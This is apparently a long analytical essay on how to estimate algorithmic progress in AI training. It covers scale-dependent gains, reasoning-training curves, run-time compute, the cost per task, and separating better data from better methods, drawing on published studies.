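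Distillation provides known capabilities with less compute but doesn't extend the frontier, because a student that only imitates its teacher can't surpass it. A student can surpass its teacher if it learns from a selection of the teacher's outputs. Suppose a teacher solves a type of problem once in a hundred attempts, and a program can check the answers. A student trained only on the correct solutions may succeed much more often than the teacher did. The improvement comes from the checking, as it does in reinforcement learning, and from the compute used for the 99 failed attempts.

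Distillation can also make frontier progress look faster than it is. A laboratory may train a very large model, keep it private, and release a smaller student that sets a new record. Outsiders then see the student's modest training run but not the larger model's. If o3 is partly a distillation of GPT-4.5, as Ho thinks possible, an estimate based on o3's own training compute leaves out the compute used to train GPT-4.5.

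### Methods that save more at larger scale

Gundlach and colleagues examined a harder case in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025, since revised). They looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' estimate implies.

They started with a small modern Transformer and replaced its components one at a time with older ones, including the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and the method of telling the network each word's position. Most of the newer components reduced training compute by less than 2x. All the tested changes together, including the move from the LSTM to the Transformer, reduced it by 7.9x, compared with the 21.7x predicted by multiplying the separate savings.

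The team then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, none above 30 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the lowest loss each design reached at each level of compute. They subtracted 1.9 from the loss first, as an estimate of the part that no model can remove. What remained fell in proportion to C^−0.067 for the LSTM and C^−0.093 for the Transformer. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of compute gives

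CEG ∝ C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28

where C is the LSTM's compute. So the Transformer's advantage nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold. In the measured range, it was 7.9x at a fairly high loss and 29x at a lower one.

The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divide compute between model size and training text. Influential advice from Jared Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 was to increase parameters as C^0.73 and tokens only as C^0.27, where C is training compute. In 2022 the Chinchilla paper found that the two should grow at about the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute the older advice wastes by assuming the Chinchilla equation is correct, and trained no models for this comparison. The calculated waste grows with scale once models are large.

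Next they extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023 budgets. At that scale the Transformer accounts for 352x, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7x and everything else for 2.6x, for a total of about 3,360x. The first two changes contribute 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The total works out to 2.1x a year over the period, compared with Ho and colleagues' estimate of 2.8x, and leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

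The experiments reach only about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the curves have to hold for another five powers of ten. If the gap between the two exponents is up to 25% smaller or larger than measured, the total could be anywhere from 485x to 35,860x, even with the curves held fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Over eleven years, those extremes equal yearly rates of 1.8x and 2.6x. The total may be too high because few people have studied how to scale an LSTM, and better settings might narrow the gap. It could also be too low, because Gundlach and colleagues assign a fixed 2x gain to mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, cites two papers that put that gain at 7x and 20x and find that it grows with compute.

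The broad result is more secure than the 3,360x, because the two designs visibly diverge within the range that the team measured. It changes how to read a yearly rate. If efficiency depends on both the date and the scale,

growth of ln A = (growth at fixed compute) + s × (growth of ln C)

where s is how strongly the efficiency gain rises with compute. With s above zero, A grows even in a year when nobody invents anything, provided that training runs get larger.

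Forethought uses figures from an earlier version of the paper to compare total gains between 2017 and 2025 under two assumptions. The gain is 21,400x (about 3.5x a year) if compute grows as it actually did, and 155x (about 1.9x a year) if compute stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Nearly all of the 155x still comes from the Transformer, so anyone who already had the Transformer in 2017 would have seen much less. At very small scales, around 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues think a decade of better methods may have given only a 20x gain, less than the 32x that Moore's law would give over ten years.

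Measured progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, for a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers each trained with more compute than the last, efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs. Relative to ordinary Transformers, the same models have a constant 2x advantage, so the growth rate is zero. If reasoning training works better on larger models, an estimator who compares every new reasoning model with a plain base model could likewise count the effect of added compute as algorithmic progress.

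### Whether reasoning training is scale-dependent

Gundlach and colleagues stopped at 2023 and left reinforcement learning out. The most detailed public curves come from Devvrit Khatri and colleagues, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours for *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They trained models on mathematics problems, tested them regularly on 1,000 problems held back from training, and found that the pass rate R follows an S-shaped curve:

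R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is reinforcement-learning compute, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and R_max is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual improvement, and B sets how steep the curve is. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the pass rate over the next 50,000.

The equation helps separate extra compute from better methods. Training for longer moves a model along the same curve, while a better recipe produces a new curve. Khatri and colleagues found that keeping the chips busier made training more efficient but left the ceiling roughly unchanged. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%.

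When ceilings differ, a recipe has no single compute-equivalent gain. Suppose two recipes with those ceilings both start at a pass rate of 20% and share the same C_mid, and B is 1 for both. The better recipe needs 2.3 times less compute to reach 45%, 5.5 times less to reach 50% and ten times less to reach 51%. Above 52% there is no ratio, because the older recipe never reaches those pass rates.

Some recipes also perform worse in small runs but better in large ones. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised its performance ceiling, and larger batches of problems had a similar effect. These choices have a CEG below 1 in a short run and above 1 in a long one, so they are scale-dependent with respect to reinforcement-learning compute.

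That doesn't settle whether reasoning training produces a larger gain on a larger *base model*, which matters more for long-run forecasts. Khatri and colleagues' comparison of a large and a small model doesn't settle it either, because the two also differed in design. Forethought thinks it's rather likely that the gain depends strongly on scale. A weak model hardly ever solves a hard problem, so it gets too few rewards to learn from, and several studies have found that small models level off early. But Forethought finds no conclusive evidence, and no published curve of the gain against training compute like the one for the Transformer. An experiment would be hard to design because reasoning training follows several other stages that can each affect the result. Much of its value also probably lies in helping models with unfamiliar tasks, and nobody has a clear way to measure that.

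Even the ceiling is uncertain. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the levelling-off usually appears only late in training, at budgets that most runs never reach. Before that, a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits about as well as the S-curve. Both reliably predicted mathematics scores at up to twice the compute used for the fit, but they predicted programming and planning scores less well. Forecasters need to predict much further ahead than one doubling. The next tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute will bring as much improvement as the last one if the straight line holds, but less if the S-curve holds, in which case developers may have been on its steep part since 2024.

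### Whether to call it progress in methods

Suppose, as before, that a method is worth 3x at 10²⁴ FLOP and 10x at 10²⁶. If a laboratory adopts it and also scales up from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, effective compute rises 1,000-fold. If we credit the method first, it accounts for 3x and the larger budget for the remaining 333x. If we credit the budget first, it accounts for 100x and the method for the remaining 10x. Both calculations are correct, and the disputed factor of 3.3 comes from combining the method with the extra compute.

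The argument for crediting that factor to the method is that compute alone would not have produced it. If nobody had invented the Transformer and developers had still been using LSTMs, the budgets of 2023 would have produced far worse models. A historian estimating the value of the invention should measure it at the scale people actually reached.

The argument against counting these gains as algorithmic progress is that they stop when compute stops growing. A small developer may also get only 3x from a method that gives a large laboratory 10x. A regulator who wants to cap the size of training runs has a similar reason to count these gains separately. Forethought points out that if most past gains depended on scale, a cap would stay effective for longer than the usual estimate of 3x a year suggests.

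Forethought doesn't think this makes slow progress certain, even if compute stays fixed. Larger experiments may reveal methods that nobody could have noticed at a smaller scale, so the methods still to be found at today's compute budgets could be better or worse than those found at earlier ones. The past rate of progress is therefore a weaker guide to the future rate, which could be faster or slower.

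If a forecast assumes that training compute keeps growing as it has, the disputed factor can stay inside A, because the conditions that produced it continue. If compute growth slows, or compute stays fixed as in forecasts of self-accelerating research, the forecaster has to remove the factor from A, which requires a value for s. For pre-training, there is a rough estimate of s from very small models. Nobody has published one for reasoning training, so any rate of algorithmic progress that includes reasoning training should be reported with the growth in both pre-training and post-training compute over the period measured.

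## Decide how to treat elicitation and run-time compute

Counting all of a model's training compute isn't enough to predict its score, which also depends on prompts, tools and thinking time. The formula E = A × C has no term for these. If a tester lets a model write ten times as much per question and its score rises, the estimator will attribute the rise to A, the efficiency factor.

Whether that is a mistake depends on the forecast. But an estimator who wants to exclude some of these gains, or report them separately, has to tell them apart, which is hard because new models usually combine several. For example, o1 had more training than GPT-4o and also generated more reasoning before answering.

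### Tell the gains apart

A model can gain a new ability from further training, or begin to reliably show one it already had. Its score can also rise because it uses more compute on each question, has tools, or has a scaffold.

| Source of the gain | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| New ability from further training | Give the base model and the trained model the same large number of attempts at each problem | The trained model solves problems that the base model never does |
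| Ability already present but seldom shown | The same comparison, or better prompts for the base model | The base model catches up |
| More thinking per question | Turn reasoning off, or give both models the same token budget | The gain shrinks |
| Tools and scaffolds | Run the same model with and without them | The gain disappears without them |

Turning reasoning off is the easiest of these tests, but it doesn't fully equalise the amount of thinking. When Epoch AI ran its benchmarks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking still wrote two to three times as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A fixed token budget corrects for this. But each token from a large model takes more compute than one from a small model, so for models of different sizes the budget should be set in operations or money. If a model has learned to write long responses, a tight budget can also cut it off before it reaches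 an answer.

Testing a model at several budgets avoids having to pick one. A METR note (2026) describes each model by a curve, s(x), the score it reaches with a budget of x in money, time or tokens. Longer thinking moves a model along its curve, while an improvement to the model changes the curve itself.

Suppose an old model scores 40 when it spends 10 cents on a question and 50 when it spends a dollar, while a new model scores 50 and 70 at the same budgets. Comparing the old model at 10 cents with the new one at a dollar gives a gain of 30 points. At equal spending, the gain is 10 points at 10 cents and 20 points at a dollar. The new model also reaches a score of 50 for a tenth of the money. All of these numbers are correct, so anyone estimating A should say which one they used.

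### How much of the reasoning gain is longer thinking

Ho and Berg attribute Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet about equally, in logarithmic terms, to reasoning training and longer thinking. They estimated the effect of longer thinking by dividing the gain with extended thinking by the gain without it, and the result roughly equaled the gain without it.

This calculation credits training with all of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gains without extended thinking, including any benefit from its longer answers. The philosopher Toby Ord corrected for that, using the same two models. He plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the number of tokens it wrote at different settings, drew a line through them, and used it to estimate what the model would have scored if it had written only as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He attributed the improvement at that length to training and the rest to longer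 thinking.

| Test | Gain at the older model's answer length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Ord's shares divide up the gain in percentage points, not in the logarithm of compute. The shares would be the same either way if scores rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute. On that assumption, a total gain of 10x would split into 1.5x from training and 6.7x from longer thinking on MATH, and into 2.4x and 4.2x on GPQA Diamond. An S-shaped curve would give different figures, but Ord found that longer thinking still had a much larger share than training.

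Ord's correction is reasonable, and his split is probably closer to the truth for these two models than an even split. But it is based on a single pair of models and three tests. If Anthropic also improved the newer model in other ways, then reasoning training contributed even less at a fixed answer length than he estimated.

But the split doesn't show what would have happened without the training. On MATH, training let the model make good use of answers up to 30 times as long. To measure how much the training mattered, an estimator would have to give the older model 30 times as many tokens too, perhaps by having it make many attempts and submit the most common answer. Suppose the older model scores 30 normally and 35 with the extra tokens, while the trained model scores 36 and 64. Training then adds 6 points with short answers and 29 with long ones. As with a method that works better at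 larger scale, the result depends on which change the estimator credits first.

How much of the gain to count should depend on the forecast's purpose. If the forecast is about what a fixed stock of chips can do, only the gain at equal run-time compute belongs in A. A forecast of when some model will first pass a hard test can use the whole gain, if someone will pay for the long answers.

Ord has also argued that reinforcement learning uses compute inefficiently. OpenAI's announcement of o1 included two charts of its scores on a mathematics competition. In one, a hundredfold increase in run-time compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%. In the other, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Since the second line is roughly half as steep, Ord concluded that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more compute to match the gain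 from 100 times more run-time compute.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) cautions against relying on the 10,000x figure. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, the charts have few points, and methods have probably improved since. In some smaller experiments, one reinforcement-learning recipe gave more than twice the slope of another.

Epoch AI also doubts that running costs will stay high. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million by December. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold, which is still about 5x a year. If reasoning makes an answer 20 times as expensive and the cost of a given score falls 5x to 10x a year, the answer will return to its original price in 16 to 22 months. An estimate that discounts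 reasoning models' gains for the cost of their long answers at launch will therefore soon become too pessimistic.

### Whether reasoning training adds abilities

Reasoning training might teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before, or only make it more likely to find solutions it would sometimes have found anyway. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts.

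One study compared base models with versions trained further with reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the set than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

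Suppose, for example, that a base model solves each of 100 problems on 5% of its attempts. After training, the model solves 60 of them on 90% of its attempts and never solves the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves about 5 problems and the trained model about 54. With 128 attempts per problem, the base model solves nearly all 100, while the trained model still solves only 60.

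A model given many attempts can also guess the right answer by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8k word problems that the models could solve. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 questions, and the trained model for 23. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, since a program has to pass all its tests.

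Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning, as practised then, mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach. They found that a model could, however, learn new ways of reasoning through distillation from a teacher model. Their experiments used open models and published training recipes, on problems with short, checkable answers. Frontier laboratories have since used far more reinforcement-learning compute on much longer tasks.

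The replies have been mixed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which longer and carefully controlled reinforcement learning extended what a model could solve, and other work that found improvement by grading the reasoning as well as the answer. The paper's own results partly support Yue and colleagues. In five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, tested on three sets of mathematics problems, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share solved within 256 attempts by half a percentage point on average.

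They think this happens because the training method compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score better than the group's average. If every attempt fails, all the scores are equal, so the model learns nothing from the problems just beyond its ability, which are the ones it would most need to learn from.

Cai and colleagues then added help from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems near the limit of what the model could solve in 256 attempts and fine-tuned it on the teacher's solutions before continuing with reinforcement learning. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose 9.8 percentage points above that of the base models. So post-training can extend what a model can solve, at least with a teacher, but this doesn't show that reinforcement learning could have done it alone.

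When a task has many steps, it is hard to say whether an ability was "already present". If a task takes 50 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it will finish about once in 70,000 attempts. Training that raises its reliability to 99% per step lets it finish about 60% of the time. The ability was arguably there before the training, but it was too unreliable for anyone to use. Epoch AI thinks that more reinforcement learning has let models do many of METR's longer tasks, which earlier models could not have done with any amount of run-time compute. It agrees with Ord that this is largely because models can now make good use of longer outputs.

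The gain stays in A for most forecasts under either answer. A base model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts needs 69 attempts for an even chance of solving it at least once, and the user then has to pick out the right answer from the wrong ones. A trained model that succeeds half the time on its first attempt is much more useful, even if it has learned nothing new.

If reasoning training only brings out abilities the base model already has, pre-training sets a ceiling on its gains, and a forecaster shouldn't extend them as an independent yearly rate. That ceiling may not be close, because all six training algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared left a large gap between the trained model's score on one attempt and the base model's score on 256. If reasoning training adds abilities, its gains could continue for as long as developers have problems and compute to train with. The experiments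 on small models support the first view when there is no teacher, and results on long tasks seem to support the second, so a forecaster should probably allow for both.

For a safety review, the first answer is more worrying. It would mean that a model can have a dangerous ability that rarely shows up when testers allow one attempt per question, but that someone could bring out later with training that uses little compute. Testers can look for such abilities by giving the model hundreds of attempts at each question.

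### Date the gain

Suppose a model finished training in 2024 and someone writes a scaffold in 2026 that makes it perform much better. A forecaster could count the gain in 2024, when the model was made, or in 2026, when anyone could first get the better result.

The choice of baseline score can change the measured rate a lot. Suppose that a tenfold increase in training compute adds 20 points, and that a 2024 model scored 40 with the scaffolds available that year but scores 50 with a newer one. A 2026 model trained with the same compute scores 60 with the newer scaffold. The estimator can compare that score with the older model's 40, for a gain of 20 points, or with its 50, for a gain of 10.

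| Score used for the 2024 model | Gain over two years | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40, as tested in 2024 | 10x | 3.2x |
| 50, retested with the 2026 scaffold | 3.2x | 1.8x |

If an estimator retests the old model with the 2026 scaffold but dates the result 2024, the record omits the scaffold's contribution to progress and wrongly implies that people could get a score of 50 in 2024. A rate that includes elicitation should date the gain to 2026, when the method appeared. To measure progress from training alone, the estimator should use the same scaffold for both models and report the lower figure.

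Faulty tests are an exception. If the 2024 tester used a poor prompt although better ones were already in common use, the original score was too low, and the correction belongs to 2024. The same applies whenever somebody could have got the higher score with the methods known at the time of the original test.

A scaffold written for new models may also do little for old ones. If the 2026 scaffold had left the 2024 model at 40, retesting would give the full 10x, and the estimator might credit all of it to training. Finding out how much is due to the scaffold requires running the 2026 model in the old scaffold as well. If it also scores 40 there, the gain came only from combining the new training with the new scaffold, and a single number for each would be misleading.

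Few published measurements hold the model fixed in this way. METR's tests of successive versions of GPT-4 come close, but the later versions had more post-training as well as better tools and scaffolds, so the results don't isolate the effect of elicitation.

The date assigned to a capability matters most for models that anyone can download. If a better scaffold makes a 2024 model dangerous in 2026, the danger began in 2026, even though nobody has trained anything new.

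### Measure the cost of a completed task

An estimator can avoid some of these problems by replacing training compute with the cost of completing a task to a given standard. This cost is roughly the number of tokens the model uses multiplied by the price per token. A model that thinks for longer costs more, so the estimator doesn't have to correct for run-time compute afterwards.

*The Price of Progress*, the source of the 5x to 10x yearly fall in price mentioned earlier, takes this approach. Its authors, Gundlach and three colleagues, combined token counts from Epoch AI with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and fitted an equation of this form:

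ln(price) = b₀ + b₁ × ln(score / (1 − score)) + b₂ × time

Price here means the cost of running a whole benchmark. For a fixed score, it falls by a factor of e^(−b₂) each year. To isolate the effect of better methods on price, the analysis includes only open-weight models, which many companies can compete to run, and removes the effect of falling hardware costs.

The resulting rate of about 3x a year depends on which models are included in the fit, and the GPQA Diamond results are a typical example. A model is "best value" here if no earlier model had both a higher score and a lower cost.

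| Models | Yearly fall in price | After removing hardware gains |
|---|---|---|
| Best value, all developers | 5.3x | 3.7x |
| Best value, open-weight only | 4.6x | 3.2x |
| All models | 3.8x | 2.6x |
| All open-weight models | 1.2x | 0.85x |

The 3.2x figure, which Tadepalli uses, has a 90% interval from 1.5x to 6.8x. With every open-weight model included, the adjusted price did not fall, although the interval for that estimate allows for a modest fall. Gundlach and colleagues argue for following the best-value models because buyers will choose them, and because developers of other models may have been aiming at something else, such as speed. That is a good reason when estimating how cheap AI can get, but it is less convincing for a claim about the methods of the whole field.

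The equation also doesn't hold training compute fixed. Suppose a developer replaces a model of 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, with one of 50 billion trained on 40 trillion, and the two score the same. Training compute has doubled and the cost of each token has roughly halved, without any new method. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* gives an example of this trade-off from a test of reasoning about long documents, where models with about a tenth of the training compute needed about ten times as many tokens to reach the same score. A falling cost per task can therefore partly reflect more training. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists the 3x for running models alongside estimates of 3x to 6x for training, but it is easy to read too much into the similarity, because the two rates measure savings in different kinds of compute.

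In the same data, the claim that half of recent progress came from spending more at run time holds only for one test and one choice of models. Among the best-value models, progress on GPQA Diamond was about half as fast once the cost of running the benchmark was held constant, which suggests that higher spending accounted for the rest. But among the seven models that set a new record on the test, holding the cost constant made no difference. On mathematics and programming, spending had a smaller effect even among the best-value models.

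In September 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate of a faster decline in cost. Luke Emberson and David Roodman tracked the cheapest model that could reach each score on five benchmarks, counting the tokens it used, and found that the cost of reaching a given score had fallen about 13x a year since 2023. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports their example of a score on GPQA Diamond that cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later.

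Costs also fall faster when a capability is new. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, they fall about 66% a quarter when a level of performance is first reached and 32% a quarter two years later, which would compound to 75x and 4.7x over a full year. Emberson and Roodman suggest that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until others catch up. If so, some of the early fall comes from competition and should not be counted in A.

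Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline in the price per token. Zhu put 782 models on a common scale of ability and compared what sellers charged for a given ability between January 2025 and July 2026. The price fell by about 1.7x a year (95% interval 1.1x to 2.4x). Nearly all of the fall came from new models that were better than existing ones but cost about the same, because companies seldom cut the price of a model already on sale. Price per token leaves out savings from models that need fewer tokens, such as those seen on FrontierMath. Zhu also covers the whole market, while Emberson and Roodman track the cheapest models.

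Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, but couldn't establish whether it had fallen. Two versions of the calculation showed a rise and one showed a fall, and all the intervals included zero. The main obstacle was that the token counts came from a single round of tests in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to assume that each model had always used the same number. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models behind the 13x estimate, and they neither confirm nor contradict that estimate.

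In one of Zhu's checks, six of the ten benchmarks that tie the ability scale together showed signs that newer models may have seen the questions in training. Removing the six hardly changed the order of the models, but it changed the distances between them, and the estimated yearly fall in price shrank from 1.7–2.4x to about 1.4–1.5x. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* converts distances on a similar scale into training compute, so its rates could be just as sensitive to the choice of benchmarks, even if the order of the models stays the same.

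While the cost of a fixed capability falls, the cost of using the best available model rises. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the record-setting model on a benchmark became 3x to 18x more expensive each year. Both trends can hold at once. If tokens become ten times cheaper but the next improvement takes a hundred times as many, the total cost rises tenfold.

The bill can rise without AI becoming uneconomic, because the newest models also do longer tasks. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compares what a model costs to run on each task with what a person would charge for it. For tasks that frontier models complete about half the time, the models cost roughly 3% as much as a person, and that share has not risen as the tasks have got longer. To forecast when AI will replace paid work, this comparison is more useful than a value for A. But forecasters can't work out from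 prices how much training compute a rival would need, so for that they still have to estimate A at a stated token budget.

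## Separate better data from better algorithms

The efficiency factor A includes savings from both better training data and better methods. Calling both algorithmic is odd, because a developer who deletes spam from the training text hasn't changed the learning algorithm.

Developers improve training data by filtering text from the web, paying experts to write examples, and building practice environments, such as imitation websites where a model attempts tasks and a program grades the result. One way to judge whether the resulting gain is algorithmic is to ask what a rival would need to copy it. Once a laboratory publishes a filtering method, anyone with the same web pages can use it. If the laboratory instead pays former bankers to write a thousand worked examples, a description of the examples is of little use to a rival, who has to get the files or pay bankers too. Environments are somewhere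 in between, because the idea is easy to copy but somebody still has to build each one.

### The case for a third term

Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that forecasters should treat compute, algorithms and data as separate terms. In the standard accounting, this means splitting A into two factors:

A = M × Q

M is the gain from better methods, and Q is the gain from better data. Millidge thinks much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is growth in Q. In his view, few recent changes in method made a large difference. The main ones were mid-training (a more selective stage between pre-training and post-training) and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and both depend heavily on data.

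Millidge's main example compares Meta's Llama 2 with the more recent Qwen3. He says the two have practically identical designs and training setups, yet Qwen3 performs so much better that matching it with Llama 2's kind of data would take orders of magnitude more compute. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on loosely filtered web pages. Qwen3's developers used a larger dataset with a lot of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which is much closer to what benchmarks test. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would still do better on obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests models on those.

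This comparison doesn't isolate data quality. For a model of a given size, training on five times as many tokens takes five times the compute, so some of Qwen3's advantage belongs in C. Millidge also points to the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI, which each had revenue of around $1 billion, apparently mostly from AI laboratories. This spending shows that laboratories value data, but it doesn't measure how much compute the data saves. He admits that his case rests mainly on experience in the field, and he suggests testing it directly by training old and new recipes on old and new data with the same compute.

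Anson Ho found the argument persuasive when he surveyed the evidence for Epoch AI. If efficiency grew 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. He doubts that the differences between their algorithms could explain that. But he isn't sure that data explains the rest, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. In his own 2024 analysis, most of the gain came from using training data, rather than parameters, more efficiently. He considers this weak evidence, since small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result.

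The split matters for forecasts because the two kinds of progress may not continue in the same way. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that developers have so far improved data mainly by drawing on what people already know or have built. Once models are better than the best experts, people will have no better examples to provide, so AI systems will have to create them, for instance by thinking for a long time about each one. Forethought expects this to slow progress but not stop it. The slowdown could be small, because in many fields laboratories already use data close to the level of the best experts, and progress there may not have slowed.

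### When an algorithm makes the data

The commenter on Byrnes's post who wanted to count reasoning training also objected to putting synthetic data in a separate category. Better synthetic data comes from better methods of generating it, so the commenter would count it as algorithmic. For example, AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go using games it played against itself as training data, but hardly anyone would say that it improved because somebody found better data. Another commenter made a similar point about filtering, since a program selected the pages in FineWeb-Edu, a popular collection of educational web text.

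Reasoning training is even harder to divide between data and algorithms, because the method and the practice problems are useless without each other. If a laboratory gets a 10x gain from having both, whichever it acquires second will seem to be worth 10x. Crediting both in full would make A equal to 100, ten times the true gain. An estimator could give each a factor of about 3.2, the square root of 10, but that equal split would be a convention rather than a measurement.

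Millidge largely accepts that data and algorithms are hard to separate. He describes the success of reinforcement learning as partly a data breakthrough, because earlier training data had made models good enough to solve some problems and earn a reward. His three terms are still useful where a developer can change the data without changing the algorithm, or the reverse. This is fairly easy with pre-training text, since a developer can train an old network design on a new corpus or a new design on an old corpus.

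### An experiment with recipes and corpora

In 2026 Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han published an experiment on the Dwarkesh Podcast website that closely resembles the one Millidge suggested. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public training recipe and a public corpus, then trained small models on combinations of them. The recipes range from GPT-2's to that of the open model OLMo-2, and cover such things as network design, the optimizer and the learning rate. The oldest corpus, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, comes from a far larger web crawl and was filtered much more carefully.

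Patel and Han trained models with budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and looked for the best balance between model size and amount of training text at each budget. They couldn't compare the models by loss because some corpora are easier to predict than others, so they used OLMES, a set of ten relatively easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the improvement in data from 2019 to 2025 was equivalent to a 12.0x increase in compute (1.51x a year), and the improvement in recipes was equivalent to a 3.7x increase (1.24x a year).

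It would be natural to multiply the two and conclude that software improved 44x over the six years. But when Patel and Han compared the 2019 recipe and corpus with the 2025 recipe and corpus, the joint gain was only 1.57x a year, which compounds to about 15x. Noise in the benchmark scores doesn't easily explain the gap. Their margins of one standard deviation put the joint gain between 11x and 20x, while even the low ends of the two separate ranges multiply to 26x. (They do think that the true uncertainty about the recipes is larger than their margins suggest.)

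Patel and Han nevertheless describe the gains as mostly independent. They base this on a different calculation, which covers a grid of 49 combinations of recipe and corpus, each trained with 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. They modelled each score as an average plus one effect for the recipe and another for the corpus, and this sum explained 88% of the variation in scores.

Effects that add up in points don't necessarily multiply in compute. Suppose that every model loses 2 points when its training compute falls to a tenth, and another 4 points when it falls from a tenth to a hundredth. A new corpus and a new recipe each add 2 points, so each alone offsets a 10x cut in compute. Together they add 4 points, which offsets only a 32x cut, so the joint gain is 32x rather than 100x. Something like this may have happened here.

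The 88% also describes the whole grid, with a single training run for each combination, while the joint gain compares only the oldest pair with the newest. If the newest recipe and the newest corpus improve some of the same things, that overlap could reduce the joint gain a lot and hardly affect the average fit.

Because of the overlap, data's share depends on which improvement the estimator credits first. If the estimator measures both separate gains from the 2019 pair, there are two ways to split the joint 15x gain.

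| Credited first | Gain from data | Gain from recipes | Data's share, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 12.0x | 1.25x | 92% |
| Recipes | About 4x | 3.7x | 52% |

Data accounts for at least half of the gain either way, which supports Millidge's view. But the published 3.24-to-1 ratio between the two separate gains is less informative than it looks.

The result may not hold for larger models either. The experiment's largest compute budget is about a millionth of the 10²⁵ FLOP used to train leading models, and Patel and Han give reasons to expect a different balance between data and algorithms at that scale. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits a lot from careful filtering. A large one can absorb poor text along with the good, and it needs so much text that strict filtering would mean training on the same pages dozens of times. Many new training recipes were also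 valuable because they kept large runs from failing, which doesn't show up as a compute saving in a small run. Patel and Han mention these missing gains when they explain why their joint rate is far below the 3x a year reported by Ho and colleagues.

Most of the corpora are also selections from the same archive of web pages. The experiment doesn't cover synthetic text or expert-written examples, which Millidge emphasises most. Filtering a fixed archive can improve the data only so much. But Patel and Han relay a remark by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that many past improvements in corpora look like things automated researchers could find by trial and error. If so, this kind of progress might speed up once AI systems do the research.

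### Reproductions of GPT-2

GPT-2 is a convenient baseline because people have reproduced it many times at ever lower cost. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* analyses a training contest that began with a recipe for reproducing it. By 2026, contestants could train a model of about 124 million parameters roughly 30 times faster on the same data. Gundlach gets his 1.6x a year by spreading this gain over the seven years since GPT-2.

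Counting only the time since the contest began would give a much higher rate. METR (2026) traced the origin of each record and found a total speedup of 31x between May 2024 and March 2026, or about 6.5x a year. But ideas taken directly from existing research account for 6.7x, adaptations of existing ideas for 3.0x, and new inventions for only 1.6x. Most of the contest's progress therefore came from catching up with what researchers already knew.

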